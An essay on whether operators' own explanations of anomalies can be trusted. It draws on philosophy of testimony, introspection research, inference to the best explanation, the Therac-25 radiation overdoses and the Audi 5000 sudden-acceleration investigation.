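# Should operators' own explanations of unexpected anomalies be accepted without independent investigation?

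## What an operator can and cannot know about an anomaly

An anomaly is an event or reading that departs from what people expected of a system, whether or not it does harm. The first explanation usually comes from the operator, meaning the person, team, company or automated system that was running or using the system at the time. Someone else, perhaps a manager, a regulator or a court, then has to decide whether to act on that explanation or check it first. Philosophers and psychologists have studied parts of this decision under other names: when to believe what other people say, how well people know the causes of their own behaviour, and when an explanation is good enough to count as true.

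Suppose a tenant runs the dishwasher overnight and finds a puddle in front of it in the morning. She tells her landlord that the door seal has failed. He can order a new seal or send someone to look.

Her call contains an observation report and a causal explanation. An observation report states what someone saw, heard or did. Hers is that the floor was dry at bedtime, the machine ran, and there was water in the morning. A causal explanation states why something happened, and hers is that the seal leaked. Several other causes would leave the same puddle. The drain hose behind the dishwasher may have worked loose, the refrigerator next to it may have a blocked drain, or a pipe in the wall may be dripping. To choose between these explanations, the landlord needs a discriminating test, which is a check whose result would differ depending on which explanation is true. A simple one is to dry the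 floor and leave the dishwasher off for a night. If the water comes back, neither the seal nor the drain hose is the source. If the floor stays dry, those two become the most likely sources, and someone has to pull the machine out and watch it run.

The tenant was in the kitchen and the landlord was not, which is an excellent reason to trust her report of what she saw. It is a much weaker reason to trust her claim that the seal caused the puddle. She was asleep when the water came out, so she inferred the cause from where the puddle lay and what she knows about dishwashers, and the landlord could make the same inference over the phone. Even an eyewitness would have only part of the evidence a causal claim needs. To say that the seal caused the puddle is to say, roughly, that the floor would have been dry with a sound seal, and nobody can see that, however close they are.

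In practice, operators' reports mix observation with diagnosis. "The dishwasher leaked" sounds like an observation, but it includes a diagnosis of where the water came from. Someone taking a report can often separate observation from diagnosis by asking what the speaker saw.

The operator's explanation is still useful. A log holds only what its designer thought to record, whereas the tenant may remember a knocking sound, an overfilled lower rack, or a smaller puddle in March that she mopped up and forgot. Her explanation is also quick. If water is still spreading, a rough guess that gets the right valve closed in a minute is more useful than a correct finding next week. And her explanation is often right, because most faults are common ones, and people who use a machine every day have seen most of those.

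It is hard to establish how often an operator's explanation is right, because few people go back to check one that seemed to work. If the landlord has a new seal fitted and the puddle never returns, everyone will credit the seal, even if the leak stopped because the fitter pushed a loose hose back into place.

### Believing a sincere guess

Philosophers call what one person tells another testimony, and hardly any of them think people could manage without it. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) cites David Hume, who thought that reasoning from other people's reports was as common and useful as any other kind of reasoning, and necessary to human life. Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing testimony.

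Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in the twentieth, held that hearers are entitled to believe what people say unless they have a defeater, which is a reason, not cancelled by anything else, to think the statement false or unlikely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the view's appeal with a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger's honesty, yet seems perfectly entitled to follow the directions. Reid compared testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he argued that nature (or God) has also disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when they should not believe it.

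The opposing tradition, which includes Hume and more recently Elizabeth Fricker, holds that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Its defenders argue that a reader with no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website would still be gullible to believe whatever the blog said. The requirement is hard to meet if the hearer must show that people in general tell the truth, because checking one person's word usually means relying on another's. Fricker also objected to that general version because testimony is not uniform. A friend may be an excellent source on her own taste in music but a poor one on politics. A more workable version requires reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular subject and occasion.

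Most of the usual examples in this debate involve something the speaker could simply know, such as a match result or a new puppy. The tenant, by contrast, is guessing about the seal, even though she is honest.

Fricker's side of the debate can easily account for the tenant's case. The landlord may have years of evidence that she is truthful and observant, which is good reason to believe her about the puddle. But that evidence doesn't show that she can diagnose dishwashers. Unless he has separate evidence that she can, he should accept her report of the puddle but not her explanation of it.

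On Reid's side the answer depends on what the landlord notices. If she says "I think it's probably the seal", or if he remembers that she was asleep, he has a reason to withhold belief. If she states it flatly and he never wonders how she knows, his standing right to believe her seems to cover her claim about the seal as fully as her claim about the puddle, which is an uncomfortable result. Some defenders of the view, including Goldberg and Henderson, add that the hearer must watch for defeaters, and a landlord who did so would ask whether she saw water coming through the door. One hybrid position requires the hearer to have some modest grounds and the speaker to be a reliable reporter, which a guesser is not, even if she is sincere.

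The two camps nearly agree on this case once the lookout requirement is added. An operator's sincerity protects the hearer against lies but not against honest mistakes, which are the risk here.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Sometimes the operator is explaining her own conduct, such as why she pressed a button or distrusted a gauge. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that having made a decision oneself helps surprisingly little in explaining it.

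In their best-known experiment, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The passers-by favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is closer to the situation of someone explaining a fault. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people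 a second hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had already shown to be useless. Everyone who saw the useless hint before the real one credited the useless hint, which was visible and plausible, and said the real one had not helped.

Nisbett ran the most telling experiment with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre, then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The experimenters varied five details between groups, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and compared the groups' judgements to measure each detail's real effect. They then asked participants how much each detail had influenced them, and put a similar question to "observers", who saw only one-line descriptions instead of the file. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is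 perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgment | Participants' reports against observers' predictions | Participants' reports against real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

On three of the four judgments, participants had almost no idea what had influenced them. On intelligence they were very accurate, but so were the observers, at .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on a shared theory about what usually influences such judgments. Participants' reports are right when that theory happens to fit the case, but they still don't come from introspection.

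Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that such reports would be less accurate as time passes, when a small cause has a large effect, and when the cause is something that failed to happen. All three conditions are common in anomalies, where a worn part or a skipped step may do serious damage and the operator is questioned days later. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about minds, so applying their list to machines is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable because an operator has no inward view of a pump at all. They also suggested that people feel certain of a cause when the possible causes are few, plausible and easy to bring to mind. If that is right, an operator's confidence is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

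Nisbett and Wilson themselves admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also admitted that the stocking shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller argued that the thesis was not falsifiable as stated and that its definition of causality denied people access to causes from the outset. They also reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They thought the useful question was when people have such access.

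More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that their shoppers had looked from left to right and held off choosing until the end. If so, a shopper who said the last pair had struck her as the best may have described her decision correctly without knowing what had influenced it. This argument defends a good deal of self-knowledge, but it is less help to an investigator, who wants to know the causes.

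The strongest evidence against the original thesis comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights by fitting models to the choices. For homes, the correlation between reported and real weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another; for films it was 0.57. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Participants also did clearly better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy, which meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson had proposed for real awareness.

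So people do seem to have some privileged view of their own choices, at least for choices of this kind. But the conditions made self-knowledge easier. Every attribute was on the screen and was a sensible reason to choose a home, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Few operators get that warning before an anomaly. The narrower finding still holds that people will fluently name a plausible cause when the real one is obscure or odd, and researchers now ask a similar question about language models' accounts of their own reasoning.

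### The explanation nobody listed

Suppose a careful landlord lists the seal, the drain hose and the refrigerator as possible causes, compares them, and settles on the seal because it best explains where the water lay. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes the modern sense of the term as using a hypothesis's explanatory merits to justify believing it.

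Bas van Fraassen's objection is that the best explanation may be the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, sets out the reasoning. Even if the best explanation of the evidence is generally true, people can only choose among the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of those is true, they need a further premise, in effect that the true explanation is on their list. If the water is coming from the pipe in the wall, which the landlord never wrote down, then ranking the other three explanations carefully will not identify the source.

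In *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, Shaffer (2021) dates the bad lot objection to 1989 and reports that philosophers widely regard it as the most serious problem for inference to the best explanation (IBE). In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the replies into those that hold the objection is fallacious, incoherent or misguided and those that concede IBE needs reformulating.

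In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) proposes that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available ones. This puts the inference fairly late in an inquiry. An operator's explanation comes at the start, and much of its value is its speed. Under Davey's rule, it can be a good reason to shut a valve or look behind the machine even when it is too early to believe it.

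The bad lot also affects the choice of test. A check that only decides between the seal and the drain hose can mislead, because ruling out one will look like proof of the other. Leaving the dishwasher off for a night is better in this respect, because if the water returns, the landlord learns that both explanations are wrong even if he hasn't thought of the pipe.

### Fresh people, fresh evidence and deeper causes

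People who doubt an operator's explanation tend to ask for an independent investigation, meaning one that gathers its own evidence and whose conclusions cannot be controlled by the party whose behavior is being explained. An inquiry can be independent because it brings in new people, who have no stake in the answer and no attachment to the first theory, or because it brings in new evidence, such as a measurement that nobody had when the operator first explained the anomaly. It can have one kind of independence without the other.

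A review by someone who wasn't involved can achieve very little by itself. The observers in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment had no pride to protect and had never seen the file, but they made the same mistakes as the participants because they applied the same theories to less information. A reviewer who reads an operator's written account and finds it plausible is in much the same position. A reviewer who knows more possible causes would do better with the same account, just as a plumber would diagnose a problem over the phone better than a layperson would.

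Fresh evidence can correct even a biased investigator, and the tenant can dry the floor and watch it as well as anyone. But whoever gathers the evidence decides what to measure, when to stop and what to report. If the tenant may have to pay for the damage, the landlord has some reason to want someone else to check the floor too. Both the evidence and the person gathering it can be more or less independent.

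Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace the causes. If the plumber finds a split in the drain hose, the split is the proximate cause, meaning the event or condition that directly produced the outcome. The root cause is a deeper factor, often organisational, without which the proximate cause would not have arisen. Here it might be the landlord's habit of replacing hoses only after they fail. An explanation can correctly identify the proximate cause but omit the root cause, leaving other flats at risk of the same flood. Where to stop is partly a matter of judgment, and the person giving the explanation may prefer to stop before reaching their own role in the failure.

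The puddle in March belongs to this deeper layer. The tenant mopped it up, nothing bad followed, and a little water on the floor came to seem normal for that dishwasher. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a repeated small fault as normal because it has not yet caused harm. Her case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) was the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster joints. Each time, they and their managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and launched again. On Vaughan's account, they were mostly following the rules as they understood them, and each safe return helped them accept the damage on the next flight.

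## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. Hospitals ran the machines, but when something went wrong they mostly relied on the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), to tell them what could and could not have happened. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson and Turner couldn't get detailed information about how AECL developed and tested its software, so they inferred much of that from its correspondence.

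### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam. To treat tissue near the surface, it sent the electrons directly into the patient, using magnets to sweep the beam and spread it to a safe concentration. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment.

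A turntable carried the equipment for each mode and rotated it into the beam's path. It also had a "field-light" position, with a mirror and a lamp that showed staff where the beam would land. Nobody expected a beam in that position, so it had no ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose. Three microswitches signalled the turntable's position to the computer. If the machine produced its X-ray current while the turntable was in the electron or field-light position, the beam would reach the patient at full strength.

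AECL had guarded against this on an earlier model, the Therac-20, with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop the beam from coming on when something is out of place. It designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and left much of this checking to software. Leveson and Turner say companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, building on code from an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the number.

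The machine stopped often. Many of its error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a minor stop, called a treatment pause, the operator could press the P key to proceed up to five times before the machine required a full reset. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most stops had nothing to do with patient safety, and pressing P became routine, much as damaged seals had for the shuttle's engineers. An operator later testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

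### Marietta and Hamilton

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone clinic in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that wasn't possible. Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, later said he had asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, which would have explained what she felt. Three days later, AECL's engineers called back and said it could not.

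Her oncologist at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her for treatment. About two weeks after the accident, Still noticed a matching red patch on her back, as if the burn had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

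AECL had answered Still's question from its knowledge of the design, so it could rule out only the faults its engineers had thought of. The clinic had no printout of the treatment to check because its machine's printout feature was disabled. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL did not investigate even then. It later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident to it before March 1986, though Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

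The next overdose came seven weeks after Marietta, on 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds with an "H-tilt" error, and the console displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing P, with the same result, until the fifth pause forced a reset. A hospital technician found nothing wrong. The patient, a 40-year-old woman with cervical cancer, described a tingling electric shock in her hip. The clinic treated six more people that day. When she returned three days later with burning pain and swelling, the staff suspected an overdose and took the machine out of service. She died of her cancer in November, but if she had lived she would have needed a hip replacement. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

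This time AECL sent an engineer. The company could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected that one of the turntable's microswitches had failed briefly. The switches produced a code of three on-or-off signals, which a single broken connection could make ambiguous. A locking plunger could also extend when the turntable was far out of position, giving the computer another false signal. AECL found these weaknesses by wiring in the error conditions it assumed were necessary for the accident. It then devised a code that stayed correct if any one switch failed, and changed the software to track the turntable as it moved.

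AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. It admitted in its final report to the FDA on the accident that it could not "be firm on the exact cause". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

### What was wrong with fixing the microswitch

AECL's experiment showed that a failed switch could give the computer false information about the turntable, but not that a switch had failed in Hamilton on 26 July. A brief failure that leaves no trace is also hard to rule out, because finding a working switch afterwards isn't evidence against it. Leveson and Turner point out that people can always attribute a software error in a machine like this to a brief hardware fault, since the software works by reading sensors and sending commands. AECL needed a record of the computer's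 internal state during the treatment to tell the two apart, but the Therac-25 did not keep one.

The figure of 100,000 depended on the same unconfirmed cause. If switch failures had accounted for half the risk of a beam with the turntable in the wrong place, and software errors for the other half, perfect switches would only have halved the risk. The risk could fall by a factor of 100,000 only if switches had accounted for at least 99.999 per cent of it, and AECL had no grounds for thinking they had. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company combined the failure probability of a microswitch with those of the other interlocks and left software out of the calculation.

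Continued use of the machine was unlikely to reveal the mistake quickly. The Hamilton machine had been in use for more than six months before the overdose, so a few months without another one were likely whether or not the repair had worked.

The repair also led people to drop a better precaution. After the accident, AECL had told users to check by eye before each treatment that the equipment on the turntable was in the right place. This check could reveal a misplaced turntable whether a switch or a program had caused the error. Once AECL had modified the machines, it told users to go back to normal procedures, which left them relying on a check that worked for the cause AECL had guessed.

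Other people had asked for protection that would work even if the guess about the cause was wrong. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for an independent interlock. It also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press P to continue. In January 1986, the clinic's lawyer asked for the potentiometer again, citing continuing trouble with the turntable. AECL did not install an independent interlock at that time, and it responded to the request about the P key by reducing the permitted retries from five to three.

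The microswitch design had weaknesses, and AECL was right to correct them, but it should not have presented the correction as a solution to the accident. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose was probably due to software, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that investigators traced to a software fault. But they say there is now no way to determine which error was responsible.

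### Yakima, December 1985

The hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its Therac-25 modified in early September 1985. That December, a woman developed parallel red stripes on her hip after a treatment there.

The staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy because it should have affected other treated areas and would not have left stripes. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the pattern on her skin. Slots in the trays that shaped the beam could have made such stripes, but by then someone had thrown the trays away, and the staff could not recreate the arrangement.

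Hospital staff wrote to AECL about the injury on 31 January 1986. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had known about the Hamilton injury since the summer of 1985 and the Marietta patient had already sued. The hospital recorded the injury as "cause unknown".

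The hospital's physicist later explained that AECL's claim of a five-orders-of-magnitude improvement in safety had persuaded the staff that the modified machine could not have malfunctioned. They therefore overlooked the injury as evidence that the modification had not solved the problem.

### Tyler, Texas

On 21 March 1986, a man was due to receive an ordinary dose of 180 rads to his back at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. The operator, a fast typist, had entered X for X-ray out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the X to an E, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The console showed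 that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so she pressed P to continue the treatment.

The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. A doctor who examined him suspected only an electric shock. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the accident.

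AECL sent two engineers, who ran tests for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, said that when he asked about other overexposures, AECL's staff told him they knew of none. The engineers then suggested that an electrical problem had shocked the patient, who had used the words "electric shock" only to describe a sensation.

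An independent engineering firm tested the electric shock theory. It found no grounding fault, and the machine did not appear capable of giving anyone a shock. This was a good test with a clear result, but it left a serious injury unexplained. The hospital had ruled out an overdose on AECL's word, and electric shock was the best of the weak explanations that remained. It should then have reconsidered an overdose. Instead, it returned the machine to service on 7 April, convinced that it was working properly, although the independent investigation had covered only a possible electrical fault.

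Four days later, the same operator made the same correction to another patient's prescription and again got Malfunction 54. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning. He described a flash of light, a sizzling sound and a feeling of fire on the side of his face. He died on 1 May.

### Reproducing Malfunction 54

Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54. It appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to trigger it at will.

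Hager then measured the dose and got a first reading of about 804 rads. He realised that the ion chamber had saturated because the radiation was too intense for it to measure. After adjusting the equipment, he found that the dose was above 4,000 rads. Saturation also explained why the console had shown the operator a small underdose. The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

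The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. According to the description that AECL gave the FDA, which Leveson and Turner tried to clarify, it worked like this:

1. The operator typed X, completed the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard program then set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
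2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and started to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds, a timing routine ran several times. It checked for edits only while another flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its own first run. From then on, it missed any edits.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed X to E and got back to the command line before the eight seconds had passed. The screen now showed electron mode, and a separate task moved the turntable to the electron position.
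5. The data-entry routine finished setting the magnets, found the completion flag still on and handed over to the next stage without rereading the mode. The program apparently had no check that compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

The patient therefore received a beam with the current meant for X-rays, without the target or filter in its path.

Reproduction is a strong test of an explanation because it can easily fail. If an electrical fault had burned the patients, fast editing should have had no effect. But Hager could produce the error message on demand, along with a dose far above the one displayed, and AECL then saw a similar result on a different machine. He also had the operator's account of making this edit before both accidents, which connected the mechanism to these patients. AECL's microswitch experiment lacked that connection because its engineers had created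 the fault conditions themselves, with no evidence that those conditions had occurred on the day of the accident.

A failure to reproduce a fault is much weaker evidence. AECL's day of tests in March showed only that its engineers had not found the conditions that triggered the fault. No one yet knew that typing speed mattered.

In Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger found the same programming error in a Therac-20. Fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's independent circuits prevented the beam from coming on. This error, a race condition, was the proximate cause of the Tyler overdoses, and the missing hardware protection was a root cause. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson writes that where engineers still use hardware backups,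 software often controls them.

### Yakima again, and a different fault

AECL had not yet installed its permanent corrections when the Yakima hospital had another accident, on 17 January 1987. A patient was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check the beam's position on film. The operator used the field-light position to line up the beam, then pressed or typed "set" to return the turntable to its treatment position. When he turned the beam on, the console showed no dose and the machine paused, and he pressed P. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest, and four days later he had stripes like those of the woman treated in 1985.

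AECL's tests again indicated that the machine was working perfectly. But the operator had forgotten to remove a film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed a new film with the turntable in the field-light position, and it appeared to match the first. His test showed where the turntable had been but not why it was there. After a week of checking hardware, AECL examined the software and found an error unrelated to the race condition at Tyler.

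Before the machine was ready for treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the machine could fire its full beam with the turntable still in the field-light position. AECL estimated that the patient had received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over the two attempts. He died in April. AECL corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value.

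The evidence for this explanation is a little weaker than at Tyler, because the investigators failed to reproduce the fault before they found it in the code. Leveson and Turner nevertheless consider it fairly well established. The hospital reopened the 1985 case because the stripes matched, and staff found that the earlier patient had a chronic skin ulcer, dead tissue under the skin and constant pain.

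### How regulators responded

The FDA became less willing to rely on AECL's account. After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. On 2 May 1986, the FDA declared the machine defective and told AECL to write again, because the letter had not described the defect or the danger. In July, the FDA asked for a detailed test plan for the corrected software. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, and claimed that its proposed corrections would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude".

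After the 1987 accident, an FDA official wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced it was free of other dangerous errors. In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart got AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and the recommendation stood until August. The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL now agreed to install the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended 17 months earlier.

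The FDA had also started checking AECL's evidence. One reviewer noticed that test data meant to prove the editing fix worked showed the opposite. AECL's quality assurance manager could not explain this at first, then called back to say that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that he and others had seen the fix work. The explanation was plausible, and AECL was to repeat the test and send a corrected data sheet.

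Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. With those protections in place, patients' safety no longer depended on AECL having correctly identified every cause of the accidents.

### Could the users have investigated?

Leveson and Turner give users most of the credit for finding the Therac-25's problems and forcing AECL to act. The work by Hager, Borger and the Yakima physicist supports this view. But these hospitals faced limits that even a more diligent physicist could not have overcome, so it does not follow that hospitals should investigate their own accidents.

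The hospitals did not see one another's accident reports. In 1986 the Yakima staff thought theirs was the only such injury because AECL had told them so. At the time, American hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents to the manufacturer, and the FDA's reporting rules did not apply to them. A government study found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. AECL was better placed to see the pattern, but it had no system for following up suspected accidents.

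The hospitals couldn't read the code either. Hager discovered how to trigger the error, but AECL supplied the explanation for it. At a meeting in March 1987, users asked for the source code, a printed record of each treatment to help diagnose faults, and an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's representative refused to release the code and said that the machine had too little memory to keep the record. He said that an independent evaluation "might not be possible" but that two outside experts had reviewed the software, though he could not name them. British courts later accepted a developer's assurances about the Post Office's Horizon accounting system on similarly little evidence.

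Hager also had some luck. The two Tyler accidents happened three weeks apart, with the same operator and the same error message, and the operator remembered her keystrokes. After the first accident, Hager had checked the machine's calibration, found it satisfactory and seen the machine go back into use. The Yakima hospital also had capable physicists, but in 1985 it had only one injury, which nobody recognised as abnormal for weeks, and by then the trays were gone.

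Rawlinson, of the Ontario Cancer Institute, thought few hospital physicists had the time or resources for a full safety assessment. In a report that Leveson and Turner quote, he suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before any hospital in a given jurisdiction used it. Such a panel would almost certainly also have needed the source code to find the errors behind the Tyler and Yakima overdoses.

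## Cars that accelerated unexpectedly: drivers' and manufacturers' explanations

At Tyler, the Therac-25's operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, and her memory helped Hager find the fault. Drivers whose cars have accelerated unexpectedly also tend to be sure that they pressed the brake. The evidence suggests that most of them were wrong. But the carmakers who told them so had an interest in blaming drivers, and Toyota was concealing real defects while it reassured the public.

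### The Audi 5000

By the late 1980s the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had thousands of reports of "sudden acceleration" in almost every make of car. In a typical report, the driver shifted out of Park and the car surged at high power until it hit something, while the brakes seemed to do nothing. Owners of the Audi 5000, which had an unusually high rate of complaints, blamed the car, while Audi blamed the drivers.

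In October 1987 the head of NHTSA ordered an independent review from the Transportation Systems Center, a research centre in the Department of Transportation. The centre was independent of Audi but less so of NHTSA, because it had already helped the agency investigate the Audi. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) reports the results. The study covered ten models, including two years of the Audi 5000, and used a panel of outside experts, including an engine specialist at MIT and the owner of a Cambridge repair garage.

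The drivers' explanation required the engine to go to full power and the brakes to fail at the same time. Afterwards, a mechanic usually found nothing wrong with either. Pollard and Sussman tested the two claims separately.

An engine reaches full power only when its throttle, the valve that lets in air, is wide open. In these cars only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open the throttle, though a frayed cable or a floor mat could hold it open. A stuck throttle usually leaves evidence a mechanic can find, so when there was none, the main suspected cause was the cruise control. The researchers ran Audi cruise controls for months in a test chamber, varying the temperature and voltage and exposing them to radio interference. NHTSA's test centre fired 25,000-volt sparks around the electronics of whole cars. None of these tests opened the throttle significantly.

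The researchers then tested whether the brakes could overcome the engine. Test drivers simulated the worst cruise-control failure, let the car accelerate for two seconds, and pressed the brake with 60 pounds of force. The two Audis stopped within 19 feet of where they had started. If an Audi with sound brakes had travelled much farther, either the driver had not braked properly or the cruise control was not to blame. Brake failure should leave physical evidence, but investigators had found such evidence in only a handful of the thousands of reported cars. The researchers could think of no plausible way for brakes to fail briefly and then recover.

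However, a car can be hard to stop with the brakes when its throttle is wide open. A Chevrolet Camaro reversing at 30 mph took 292 feet to stop with the throttle held wide open, compared with 54 feet with it closed. Stopping the three most powerful rear-wheel-drive cars as quickly as possible took between 175 and 200 pounds of force, which is more than about half of women can exert. A driver with a stuck throttle might therefore reasonably say that the brakes had failed, and Pollard and Sussman accepted that stuck throttles had caused a number of incidents. For the vast majority of cases with no evident malfunction, such as a stuck throttle or a cruise-control fault, they concluded that the most probable explanation was pedal misapplication, meaning that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or along with it.

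This is an argument by elimination, so it could fail if the true cause was missing from the list. The patterns in the complaints test the conclusion in a different way. Almost none of the complaints involved manual transmissions, although manual and automatic cars shared most of the parts that might have failed. Drivers must place both feet correctly to set off in a manual car, which makes a pedal error much less likely. Complaints also fell steeply as cars accumulated miles, which makes sense if drivers were getting used to unfamiliar pedals. If worn wiring were the cause, complaints should have risen with mileage.

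Some Audis had a shift lock, which prevents the driver from shifting out of Park without pressing the brake. Between September 1986 and November 1988, their complaint rate was about 60 per cent lower than that of Audis without one. Pedal error would explain the difference. But a driver whose foot is already on the brake can also hold the car against an engine surge, so the lower rate does not rule out a fault that caused surges. It is evidence against the idea that drivers were already pressing the brake and the brakes were failing.

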